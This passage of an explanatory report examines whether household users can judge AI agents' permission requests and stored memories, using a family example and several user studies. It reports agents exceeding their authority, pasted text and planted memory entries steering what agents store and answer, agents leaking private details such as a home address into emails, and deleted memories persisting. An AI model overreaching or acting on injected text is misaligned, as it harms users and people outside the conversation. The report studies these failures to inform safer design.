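Some of the gap could exist because users see plans less often. They may have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often in the middle of other work, whereas one plan covers many steps. Plans are probably also easier to read, because a description of what the agent intends to do requires less technical knowledge than a command.

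Or the plans may be worse. A user may reject a safe plan just because they want the task done another way. Anthropic thinks that most single prompts are for safe, routine commands, which people ought to approve.

Users who judge plans and commands equally well could still produce these two rates. Suppose 40% of plans are unsuitable, and users reject 80% of those and 12% of the good ones. Their d′ would be about 2, and they would reject about 39% of all plans. Now suppose only 1% of commands are bad. Users with the same d′ who were more reluctant to refuse might reject 52% of the bad commands and 2.5% of the good ones, or about 3% of all commands.

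So the gap alone doesn't show that people are careless with commands. The planted commands are better evidence, because testers refused 13.6% of them, not 52%. To find out why plans get more scrutiny, researchers could plant bad plans and bad commands equally often and describe both in equally plain language.

Many users turn off repeated prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let at least some commands run without asking, and 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. Carol's agent offers her a similar option on Friday when it asks to stop checking with her about purchases under $40.

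### When ignoring a request makes sense

Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice rather than being careless. Following the advice takes everyone a little effort every day, while the harm it prevents falls on a few people, and usually only once.

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. In general, following advice is worthwhile only if the effort is less than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

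Security experts tend to describe the worst case, but Herley says users respond to the average one. His main example was browser identity warnings. He found no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm, so people who clicked past them were not being foolish.

Herley's examples mostly involve a harm that happens once, but a bad skill can do harm every time the agent uses it. His rule can be extended to cover this:

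value of reading = p × c × h × n

Here p is the chance that something is wrong with the request, c is the chance that the user would spot it by reading, h is the harm each time the agent acts on it, and n is the number of times the agent does so before somebody notices.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that Carol's lunch skill picks a payment option with an avoidable $3 fee, and a 50% chance that she would spot this by reading the skill. For a single payment, reading is worth 1.5 cents. Herley values an hour of a user's time at twice the US minimum wage, or $14.50, so 1.5 cents is worth about four seconds of Carol's time. If the agent uses the skill every week for a 36-week school year and nobody notices the fee, reading is worth 54 cents, or a little over two minutes.

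Lasting effects therefore make reading more worthwhile, but only up to a point. Two minutes is more than enough for the penicillin note, which takes three seconds to read, but far too little for a skill of nearly 4,000 words, which would take about 17 minutes. Carol could reasonably skip that file unless it might do much more damage than a $3 fee. Even then, reading it would have no value if she couldn't recognize the problem (c = 0), however large the harm.

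Herley also trusts users' judgement partly because so many of them have ignored advice without apparent ill effect, but this is weaker evidence for kept items. The harm may come months after the approval, in a different task, and the user may never connect the two. Carol might approve forty notes, see nothing go wrong and conclude that reading them is pointless, even though one of them has already led the agent to send Elsie's medical details to somebody who shouldn't have them.

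She also doesn't know how large the risk is. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) used a simulated bank account to measure how rational people's security decisions are, and made the risk of a break-in clear to participants. No approval request gives Carol the value of p, and she can't work it out from experience if she never learns which of her approvals were mistakes.

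The harm may also fall on someone other than the person who approves the request. Herley points out that banks absorbed most losses from online fraud, which gave their customers less reason to take precautions. If Elsie's medical history were disclosed, she would bear the harm even though someone else tapped yes, and unlike a fraud loss, it couldn't be refunded.

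## What do people without technical training approve when an agent oversteps?

An agent can overreach, or go beyond the task the user gave it, without anyone attacking it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested 24 combinations of AI model and agent software in 6,864 simulated runs. Agents exceeded their authority at a rate of 23.5% under ordinary pressures and 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. The tests were meant to tempt the agents, so household users probably see overreach less often.

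Whether a user would stop an agent from overstepping depends partly on how readable its request is. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but those were lines of code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people who don't work in software, using requests that anybody could read.

### Eighteen requests in plain words

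Yan recruited US adults online in August 2026 and kept 113 after exclusions. Each supervised an agent through the same scripted day, in which it sorted out an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The agent took or proposed 18 actions. Eleven were required for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach. The requests gave the amount, recipient or data involved, and participants saw a technical tool name only if they opened an information box.

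The participants controlled the agent in one of three ways. One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another 44 approved or refused only the actions that an AI model passed on to them. The model had let eight required actions through and passed on ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They then saw a request only when an action fell under an "ask" rule.

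The table gives the share of people who approved each case of overreach when the software asked them. The number in brackets is how many of the people who set rules saw each request, which varied with their rules.

| Overreach | Approved every action singly | Decided what the model passed on | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% (31) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% (31) |
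| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% (29) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% (23) |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% (23) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% (31) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% (31) |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the tasks didn't require it, and someone who approved the insurance may have wanted insurance. A good human assistant might call the airport unprompted to check on a flight, and nearly everyone allowed the agent to do so.

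In the group that decided on each action separately, the $12 insurance, reading private messages, permanently deleting a file and reading bank transactions each got 12 approvals out of 34. If people had been weighing the possible harm, fewer should have approved reading the messages than the insurance. They may instead have been asking whether they had requested the action, a simpler question that a household user can answer. The totals also can't rule out that the same 12 people approved nearly everything.

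### Why did the people who set rules approve more?

People who set rules in advance stopped only 40% of the overreach, even though they could think about what they wanted before the agent was waiting for an answer. The group with the model stopped 54%, and the group that decided on each action individually stopped 60%. After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan put the gap between the rule-setters and the people who decided individually at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rule-setters and the group with the model was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

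Most of the 140 rules left the decision until the case came up: 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under the "ask" rules, the agent referred 199 cases of overreach to the people who had written the rules, and they approved 133 (67%). The agent carried out another 15 automatically under "allow" rules. So a person had approved, at the time, about nine in ten of the 148 cases that the agent carried out in this group.

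Choosing "ask" is understandable, because a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. Six of the "never" rules covered spending, sending or deleting, and they blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. But every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything the tasks required. Participants couldn't have known that in advance, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for private data. Most of those who chose "ask" later let the agent read the bank transactions and the private messages.

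That explains why the requests came back, but not why the rule-setters approved so many more of them than other people did. Part of the difference is that people who felt strongly about their private messages could set "never" and avoid seeing the request, so those who did see it were probably more relaxed to begin with. But this can explain only a small part of the gap. If everyone with a "never" rule had been asked and refused, and everyone with an "allow" rule had been asked and approved, the approval rate for the whole group would have been 148 out of 245, or 60%, still well above 40%.

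The rule-setters don't seem to have been rushing either. They spent about nine seconds on each request, compared with about eight for the people who approved everything, although some of the requests in that group were very easy. In the group with the model, seven requests in ten were overreach, and people approved fewer of them, so it isn't enough to say that the rule-setters expected most requests to be fine and were caught out when about half were overreach.

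Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already been careful. When an agent asks because the user told it to "ask me first", the user might also see the request as a sign of good behavior and be more inclined to say yes. Yan's experiment can't test either idea, since the groups differed in several ways at once and nobody asked participants for their reasons.

Some people approved things they had earlier said an assistant should never do. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. Among the rule-setters, Yan matched 56 later requests for overreach to an earlier answer of "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the particular case. But if Carol tells her agent to ask before it opens her messages because she can't imagine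 agreeing, she shouldn't assume that she will refuse when it asks.

She might not notice any loss of protection. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, and the rule-setters did not differ reliably from either of the other groups. The three groups also gave similar ratings for how well they understood their decisions and how willing they would be to use the system for a real assistant.

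People who set rules answered an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18. But writing the rules also took time, and their total of 129 seconds wasn't reliably shorter than the 142 seconds spent by people who approved everything. The saving would presumably grow over a month of real use, because people would write the rules only once.

The software at first assigned people to the three groups at random, but Yan later recruited extra people who could join only the rule-setters, and they could have differed from everyone else. When Yan reanalysed the data without these later recruits, the gap between the rule-setters and those who approved everything was 25 points, slightly larger than in the original analysis. The reanalysis included just 16 rule-setters, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

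### How well could people tell overreach from the task?

The group that approved everything singly provides both of the numbers needed for d′, the measure of how well someone can tell bad requests from good ones. They refused 59.6% of the overreach (H) and 5.9% of the required actions (F):

d′ = z(59.6%) − z(5.9%) ≈ 0.24 + 1.56 ≈ 1.8

The average participant refused about four of the seven cases of overreach and less than one of the 11 required actions. Excluding the call to the airport, which many people would welcome, raises H to about 68% and d′ to about 2.0. These figures are for the whole group, so some individuals could have done much better or worse.

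This is encouraging for Carol. The participants had no software background and spent about eight seconds on each decision, yet they did far better than chance. They could do this because the request made clear what the action would do. A person who reads "Post publicly that you're going traveling" only has to decide whether they asked for that.

Testers in the coding experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but the gap between that figure and this result doesn't show that plain wording makes people several times better at spotting trouble. The two experiments differ in too many other ways. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for its testers, so their d′ can't be calculated. The bad requests were also of different kinds, since a destructive command can look like part of the job, whereas a lounge pass is harmless but unrequested.

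Yan's participants also had more reason to be suspicious than Anthropic's testers did. Yan told participants to make decisions as if they were supervising a new assistant, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach. They had also just answered the eight opening questions, five of which described an assistant doing something the user hadn't asked for, such as buying an optional extra or reading private messages, so they had already seen nearly a list of the overreach to come. A household user like Carol gets no such preview, so she would probably refuse less overreach than they did.

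Carol would also see overreach less often than Yan's participants did, so a larger share of her refusals would be mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests were overreach and she had the same H and F as they did. She would refuse about six of those 10, but also about 58 of the 990 good requests, so only about one refusal in eleven would be of a bad request. Most people would find this annoying and start refusing less.

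The experiment is weak evidence of how Carol would behave in the third month. It took about 11 minutes, which is too short for much habituation, and the money and messages weren't real. People might guard their own bank account more closely than an imaginary one, but they might also be busier.

### Oversteps inside a useful message

A plain description helps only if it mentions the overstep. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They asked 300 people in the US to write a message or post in one of six situations, such as answering a friend who wants help with a job opportunity. Participants then read an agent's version, which always included something sensitive, and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. In the job example, the agent's version told the friend about another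 candidate's traumatic experience.

Nearly half of the participants (48%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. Zhang and colleagues then pointed out the sensitive details and asked how harmful it would be to share each one. In their own drafts, people had on average disclosed 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. In the versions they accepted, the figure was 55.0%. The 55.0% counts "both are good" as accepting the agent's version, on the grounds that a real agent would send its own draft unless the user objected. Counting only the people who preferred the agent's version, the figure was 38.4%, still more than twice the figure for their own drafts.

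Only 28% of participants both chose their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. Many others, including some who picked the safer version, chose for reasons such as tone or catchy wording. They could judge the details, since they rated them as harmful once someone had listed them separately, but they had missed them while reading for something else. Most participants (64%) said they would rather review an agent's message than let it go out automatically.

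Zhang and colleagues used drafts from older models and deliberately picked ones that leaked every sensitive item, so the experiment doesn't show how often a current agent would leak such information. Its findings about readers still seem relevant. If Carol's agent showed her a friendly, well-written email and asked "Shall I send this to the new babysitter?", she might approve it without noticing that the third paragraph gave the dates of the family holiday.

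### Sharing something once or always

Yan's single approvals each covered only one action. A user who chooses "always share" also decides about future occasions, which is closer to what Carol does when she lets an agent keep something. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about tasks, such as retrieving tax details, in which the assistant asked to pass certain data to a tool. For each piece of data, they could say yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time.

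When the assistant requested only data the task needed, 83% of people chose "always share" at least once. They chose it for about a third of the data overall, "never share" for about a tenth, and one of the two temporary answers for the rest. "Always share" made up 56% of answers about entertainment but only 22% of answers about finance.

Participants in Wu and colleagues' study were more willing to give permanent answers than those in Yan's, who left four in five rules at "ask". This may be because Wu and colleagues asked about specific data going to a particular tool for a particular task. It is easier to decide permanently whether a film database may see which films you like than whether an agent may "access private information". The studies differed in other ways too, but this explanation fits Yan's suggestion that the four categories may have been too broad.

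In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need. On those five, 26% of people never chose "always share", compared with 17% on the other 15, and 79% chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68%. The first difference may partly reflect the smaller number of questions, which gave people fewer chances to choose "always share". But fewer chances can't explain why more people chose "never share", so some people clearly noticed that something was wrong.

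Participants often didn't notice when an agent asked for data it didn't need. Only 3% never shared anything unnecessary, even though every question carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. Before the permission questions, Wu and colleagues had asked people to pick out the data that various tasks required, so they could compare people's beliefs with the actual requirements. When people correctly thought a piece of data was unnecessary, they refused to share it 62.5% of the time. When they wrongly thought it was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, and for 30% of such data they chose "always share".

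So much of the trouble came from people not knowing what the task needed, and caring more about privacy wouldn't have fixed that. Carol knows that a school lunch payment doesn't require her bank transactions, but she may not know whether it requires her date of birth. If the agent says it does, she will probably believe it.

### Could software learn the user's answers?

Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's decisions, so that an assistant could make some of them for the user. They gave a language model the user's earlier decisions and a description of the user, including age range, education and attitudes to privacy. A second program looked for people who had made similar choices, much as an online shop recommends products, and gave the model its most confident guesses about what this user would want. The model then predicted whether the user would share the data and gave a confidence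 score.

It predicted users' decisions correctly 85.1% of the time. On the quarter of decisions where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, so a cautious design could let it handle those and leave the rest to the user. With no record of the user's past decisions, its accuracy was only 66.9%, which is worse than the 69% it would have achieved by always predicting "share". With a history of one to four tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

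The system's accuracy was 100% for hobbies but 59% for payment details, where people disagreed with one another much more. Overall, the system would have shared about 15% of the data that people wanted to withhold. For one person whose choices varied a lot between subjects, it was right only 49% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also tested the system only on permanent answers, leaving out every "ask me next time". People who gave permanent answers had presumably made up their minds, so the figures don't show how well the system would do when users are unsure and would most welcome help. The system also learned to predict what people choose, including their mistakes. If Carol has shared her date of birth with six tools that didn't need it, an accurate system would predict that she will share it with a seventh.

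### From single actions to things an agent keeps

Neither Yan nor Wu and colleagues asked anyone to approve a stored fact, a new skill or a change to the agent's own instructions. Yan's rules were standing permissions of a sort, but they lasted for only one short session. People who chose "always share" in Wu and colleagues' study never saw what that choice led to.

The results probably carry over best to Friday's request, in which Carol's agent asks to stop checking with her before spending less than $40. She can understand spending money as easily as Yan's participants could. When they set a rule for it, 31 of 35 chose "ask", so most people in her position might well turn the agent down. But the participants chose from three options before the day began. Carol gets a yes-or-no question from an agent that has just made several purchases she was happy with, and neither experiment tested that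 situation.

Carol is in much the same position with Tuesday's lunch skill as the people who read the agent's drafts. The skill is useful and does what she wanted, and anything wrong with it would be a detail in the middle.

Monday's request about Elsie's allergy is as plain as any of Yan's, but it doesn't specify what the agent will do if Carol says yes, as "Read your private messages" does. People in Wu and colleagues' study were often happy for an assistant to send health details to a hospital booking tool every time, but they withheld a child's name in 65% of cases. Elsie's allergy is a health detail about a child, and Carol might want the agent to share it with the hospital every time but ask her before sharing it with the summer camp.

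## Can a household user judge a stored fact?

When Carol taps yes under "Should I remember that Elsie is allergic to penicillin?", she settles several questions at once: whether the fact is true, whether it is sensitive, where the agent got it, what the agent might infer from it, where the agent will use it, whom else it concerns, and whether she could delete it later. Carol can answer the first two better than anyone at a software company. Nobody can fully answer the questions about inference and use when she taps yes, because they depend on things the agent hasn't done yet.

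### Most stored facts arrive without a question

ChatGPT users have seldom made this kind of decision. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 people who had obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR and donated them. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 facts about 65 of these people. Only 84 (4%) followed a message in which the user asked it to remember something.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same share in a very different group. Of 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 4.6% followed a direct command.

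Both teams found requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "save to memory", so they would have missed a request such as "for next time, my daughter can't have penicillin". The true share is probably a little higher. People may also have been happy with many of the facts they never asked ChatGPT to save. But they first had to notice that those facts had been saved, and the "memory updated" message didn't appear every time when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature.

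Users also seem to trust the result. For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, who thought its memory was detailed, accurate and unable to forget. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. Twenty interviews can't show how common this is, but someone who believes a memory is accurate has little reason to check it.

### Is it true, and is it sensitive?

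Carol took Elsie to the doctor, so she can tell at once whether the note matches what the doctor said. The agent isn't asking her to determine whether Elsie would still react today, which would take an allergy test.

Most stored facts reflect what users said. Dash and colleagues had an AI model compare each one with the conversation it came from and with facts ChatGPT had stored earlier. The model rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some low ratings are unfair because the model had no access to files that people had uploaded. On the other hand, an early mistake could count as support for a later one, but this probably made little difference, since the average rating fell only from 4.25 to 4.11 out of 5 when the model had only the conversation.

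The user would usually spot the mistakes. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Another asked it to give someone, apparently a character in a story, a more interesting occupation, and it stored that this person had become creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. If ChatGPT had asked first, either user could have corrected it in a second or two.

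Omissions are harder to notice. "Elsie is allergic to penicillin" doesn't say whether she had a rash or struggled to breathe, which a doctor would want to know. It also has no date. Zaman and Hoque describe passing symptoms that were stored as lasting traits, such as a note that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They give examples but no count, so it isn't clear how often this happens. Someone who approves a note about a cough while it is true will see nothing wrong with it, but it may be false by the end of the month.

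Carol is also the right person to judge how sensitive the allergy information is, since families differ about this. A company's general policy is a poor substitute for her judgment. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Yet 7% of the stored facts contained the kinds of data the GDPR protects most strictly, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. These figures are rough, because an AI model classified the facts and agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time.

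Some facts feel more private than their legal category suggests. About half of the stored facts (52%) described the user's mind, usually a wish or a goal. One recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions, which Carol might mind much more than a record of her name.

Zaman and Hoque conclude that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk health details, but their counts don't support this well. An AI model rated 3.6% of the memory entries and 3.6% of the conversations as posing a high or extreme privacy risk. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have saved the riskiest details at a higher rate, but it didn't leave them out either.

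### Where did the agent get it?

Carol's agent learned of the allergy in an email from the pediatrician's office, about as good a source as she could want. But it doesn't mention the email when it asks her whether to keep the fact. The request would have looked the same if the agent had found the sentence in a parenting newsletter, written about somebody else's child.

The source matters because an agent can mistake text it is reading for an instruction from its user. *FORGETMENOT*, the audit of five commercial agents, tested this with invented people, each described by 83 personal details. In one version, the user mentioned the details in ordinary chats. In the other, the user pasted in an email or document that contained the details along with phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a task such as a summary, without wanting the agent to keep anything.

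Pasted text raised the share of details that Copilot stored from 40% to 65%, and Claude's share from 31% to 47%. Gemini's share rose by 11 percentage points, and ChatGPT's, already 81%, rose by 4. Going by the published averages, Replika, a companion chatbot, stored about 12 points less. In four of the five products, then, text written by someone other than the user could lead to more storage.

Those details were true of the invented user, so the audit shows that pasted text can make an agent store unwanted details, but not that it can make the agent store false ones. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after a false entry is in memory. In *HEAMS*, a set of tests for the software that manages an agent's memory, they placed misleading or malicious entries directly in the memory of MilaMem, a prototype they had built. The entry influenced the agent's later answer in 60%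 of 360 attempts. When another AI model screened entries before MilaMem saved them, the figure fell to 15%.

The two experiments give Carol good reason to care about where a stored fact came from, although neither followed a false statement from an email into memory and then into an answer. "The school has a new account for lunch payments" is an ordinary thing for an agent to remember. She could judge it quite well if she knew it came from a sender she had never heard of, but hardly at all from the sentence alone.

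ChatGPT gives some information about sources, but only after it has used a fact, and by then a false one may have been in memory for months. OpenAI says a Sources list may appear below an answer, showing the past chat, file or connected email that contributed to it, and that the list may be incomplete.

### What will the agent make of it later?

A helpful agent should infer from Monday's note that Elsie can't have amoxicillin, because it is a kind of penicillin. A less helpful one might conclude that she is a sickly child and steer Carol towards expensive health insurance. Carol can't check either inference when she taps yes, because the agent hasn't made it yet. Tom's Guide points out that users can take just seconds to spot and delete a wrong fact they stated, while a wrong assumption the system made on its own is the hardest kind of error to see.

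The note may also change. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), which announced ChatGPT's self-updating memory, gives the example of a memory that says the user is going to Singapore in July. After the trip, the software automatically changes this to say that the user went to Singapore in July 2026, and ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there.

That revision is harmless, but the same process could change what a note means. Suppose Carol mentions in March that the doctor wants to test whether Elsie is still allergic. A background process might update the note to "Elsie may no longer be allergic to penicillin". This is a fair summary of the conversation, but it would be dangerous to pass on to a babysitter, and Carol approved only the earlier sentence. Hermes would hold such an edit until she approved it, whereas ChatGPT's memory updates automatically.

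Leaving every note exactly as the user approved it would be a mistake too, because facts go out of date. Software that revised notes well would help. In one test by Goel and colleagues, there were 400 scenarios in which something an agent had stored was no longer true. Across five memory designs, the agent passed between 36% and 70% of the checks on whether it recognized this and answered accordingly.

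Carol approves a specific sentence, but the software may later reword it. Asking her about every change of tense would bring back the problem of too many requests. But a change from "is allergic" to "may no longer be allergic" seems worth asking about, because it could lead someone to give Elsie the wrong medicine.

Background revision has also made ChatGPT's memory harder for outsiders to study. The 2,050 facts and the 7,051 updates came from individual entries in exported histories. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026, ChatGPT showed a memory summary by default instead of those entries and, as far as they could tell, exports no longer included them.

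### Where will the agent use it?

A note does nothing until the software puts it in front of the model. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express this as a product:

effect of a note on an answer = chance that the software retrieves it × difference it makes once retrieved

Hermes copies all its notes into every session, so the first factor is always 1. Systems with larger memories search for notes that seem relevant, and the search can miss some that matter. Behnam and Wang found that ordinary retrieval missed 54% of the notes needed to answer the questions in one standard test and 67% in another. Carol might approve the penicillin note and rely on the agent to mention it to an urgent-care clinic, but the agent could fail to do so if its search missed the note that day.

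The researchers also tried to predict how useful a note would be for new questions from how useful it had been for earlier ones, but none of their methods worked. They had full records of past questions, so Carol can't be blamed for not knowing which future questions will involve the allergy.

The opposite failure is using a note where it doesn't belong. Goel and colleagues gave an agent personal details and 729 message-writing tasks. Only some of the details were appropriate for each recipient. With one memory system, HippoRAG, a judging model rated 95% of the messages helpful, but 72% revealed at least one detail they shouldn't have. Without any memory, 3% revealed such a detail, but only 34% were rated helpful.

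MilaMem struck the best compromise between privacy and helpfulness when an additional AI check reviewed each sensitive note before the agent could see it. The share of messages that revealed something inappropriate fell from 58% to a still high 32%, while the share rated helpful fell only from 75% to 70%.

*FORGETMENOT* tested leakage in a commercial product by having Gemini send emails. Of the correct details it might have disclosed, Gemini put 31.9% into emails to a third party, even though nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. It revealed 59 of the 83 details (71%) at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage. The prompts were meant to draw the details out, so these aren't the rates in everyday use. The researchers tested only Gemini because the other agents didn't send emails on their own.

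People who have had stored facts turn up in the wrong place want to control where those facts are used. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (*When Disability Disclosure Travels*, 2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the US about what they tell AI assistants. Memory saved them from repeatedly explaining their needs, but it also brought facts about their disabilities into conversations where they didn't belong. An assistant used by one of the researchers, who is disabled herself, inserted her typing speed into unrelated emails.

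The participants wanted to control a fact's scope, its source, how long the assistant kept it and who had access to it. Eight of them discussed having a switch for each thing they said, and four of those didn't want one. The group is small and has much more experience with technology than Carol, but their reasoning fits her case because Monday's yes or no can't record who may learn about the allergy.

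### Can she see what the agent has kept?

Carol could judge her notes later if she could read them all. *FORGETMENOT* checked whether users can read everything a product has stored. After the chats with the invented people, the researchers deleted the chat histories, kept the stored memories and looked for each detail in three ways. They read the memory list that the product showed its user, asked a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each detail separately. The table gives the share of the 83 details that each method found after ordinary chats.

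| Agent | Memory list | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% | 34% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% | 31% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% | 59% |
| Average | 21% | 23% | 42% | 49% |

On average, asking specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the visible list did, so the list showed about half as many. The gap was about 26 points when users had pasted in text with phrases like "remember this". The products differ a lot. Claude revealed as many details in its list as in its answers to specific questions, while Gemini and Copilot showed nothing in a list.

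The test used free accounts and only two invented people, so small differences between products mean little. Some of the hidden details may have come from chats that the companies hadn't finished deleting, rather than from a secret memory file. For Carol the result would be the same, because the agent would have information that its list didn't show.

Specific questions don't help a household user much, because she has to know what to ask. Carol would think to ask about the penicillin, since she approved it, but not about whether the agent had noted that she sounded worried about money in October. Even a direct question may get a wrong answer. In one example from the audit, Copilot said it hadn't stored the user's birth date, then revealed it when the prompt was worded differently.

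OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary is a high-level view that may leave out less relevant details, details unsuitable for a summary, and details from sources that it doesn't display individually. This is reasonable for something meant to be read in a minute, but a user who reads the whole summary and finds nothing wrong still hasn't checked the details it leaves out.

Asking the agent what it has stored works moderately well. In 320 scenarios, Goel and colleagues had a user ask what was in memory on some topic. A judging model scored the answers on whether they were complete, avoided invented details, gave the source, and said if the fact was still current. Average scores for the five memory systems ranged from 66% to 84%. Answers could earn partial credit, so a score of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of answers were fully correct.

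### Can she correct it or get rid of it?

An approval matters less if the user can reverse it. Suppose a test shows that Elsie isn't allergic after all, and Carol tells the agent. The agent then has to change the note and anything it had concluded from the note, such as that the camp nurse should avoid amoxicillin.

Goel and colleagues tested corrections of this kind. They counted a correction as successful only if the agent had known the original fact and afterwards gave only the new answer to questions that depended on that fact. By this strict standard, the best systems succeeded with 3.7% of 164 corrections. The answer "Elsie was allergic, but the test was clear" would satisfy Carol but might well have counted as a failure. Even so, the result suggests that correcting one sentence seldom corrects everything that follows from it.

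Requests to forget something did better but still mostly failed. MilaMem erased 47% of the 100 facts users asked it to delete, Letta erased 19%, and the other three erased none. Some of those three weren't designed to delete on request, or had a delete function the test didn't use. Even MilaMem only hides a deleted memory from searches, while the original text stays in a log. These are research and developer systems, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT or a dot would fail.

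*FORGETMENOT* tested commercial products more directly. The researchers deleted both the chats and the stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail again. ChatGPT gave the correct detail in 26.7% of its answers, compared with 35.0% when they had deleted only the chats. Claude's rate fell from 10.1% to 0.6% and Gemini's from 10.3% to zero. Copilot's rate hardly changed on the accounts with ordinary chats, at 23.8%, but dropped to 1.9% on the accounts with pasted text. Because one product's results varied this much, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

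Two days may also have been too short for the deletion to take full effect. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, and it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. The audit therefore shows that deletion isn't immediate, but not that the details would have remained a month later.

One fact can be in several places, which is part of the difficulty for users. If ChatGPT had saved the penicillin note, Carol would have to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned the allergy. OpenAI also tells users to remove the information from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. If Carol deleted only the chat, the saved memory would remain. Turning memory off doesn't delete her chats, and ChatGPT may learn from them again if she turns memory back on.

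The pediatrician's email is the most awkward of these places. The agent could find the allergy again as long as the email stays in Carol's inbox and the agent can read it. To prevent that, Carol would have to delete a doctor's email she may need or disconnect her inbox from an agent she uses mainly for email.

ChatGPT also has an option called "Don't mention this again", which makes it less likely to bring up a piece of information but doesn't delete the source. A user who taps it and hears no more about the subject could easily believe the information is gone. Because keeping a fact out of memory is much easier than removing it later, some people favor rules that prevent whole categories of facts from being stored.

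### People who were never asked

The penicillin note is about Elsie, who is seven and hasn't been asked about it. Parents routinely make medical decisions for young children, and here Carol's interests and her daughter's are the same. A parent's and a child's interests may differ over other facts. Owen, who is ten, might be mortified to learn that the agent keeps a note about his trouble with reading, even if it helps in finding a tutor. The note could also outlast his childhood, because several of the privacy policies that *FORGETMENOT* reviewed don't make clear how long the company keeps a memory.

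Agents store a good deal about families. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found names in 1,770 of the stored facts (14.6%) in donated ChatGPT histories, and family details such as marital status, children or parents in 452 (3.7%). Many of the names could be the users' own. In the email experiment, Gemini revealed details including family members' names and a mother's maiden name, which some banks still ask for as a security check.

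Adults outside the conversation are in a weaker position than Elsie, because nobody is responsible for their interests. A partner who puts a counseling appointment in a shared calendar is telling the household, not an AI agent. Carol could understand exactly what a note about the appointment contains and still have no right to approve it on the partner's behalf. The most sensible thing she can do is ask the partner, but no approval request prompts her to do that.

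Suppose Owen's friend Max is coming to a birthday party on Saturday and can't eat gluten. Carol wants the agent to remember this when it orders the food. The agent only needs to know that "one guest on Saturday can't eat gluten", without Max's name or a diagnosis, and it doesn't need to keep that after the party. The people Taheri and colleagues interviewed often protected themselves in the same way, by telling an assistant what they needed without naming their disability.

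Software could help with the rewording. Dash and colleagues trained AI models to rewrite questions so that they no longer linked a sensitive fact to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the rewritten questions avoided the link. Rewording would protect Max less reliably, because an agent with access to the guest list and his mother's emails could still work out who he is.

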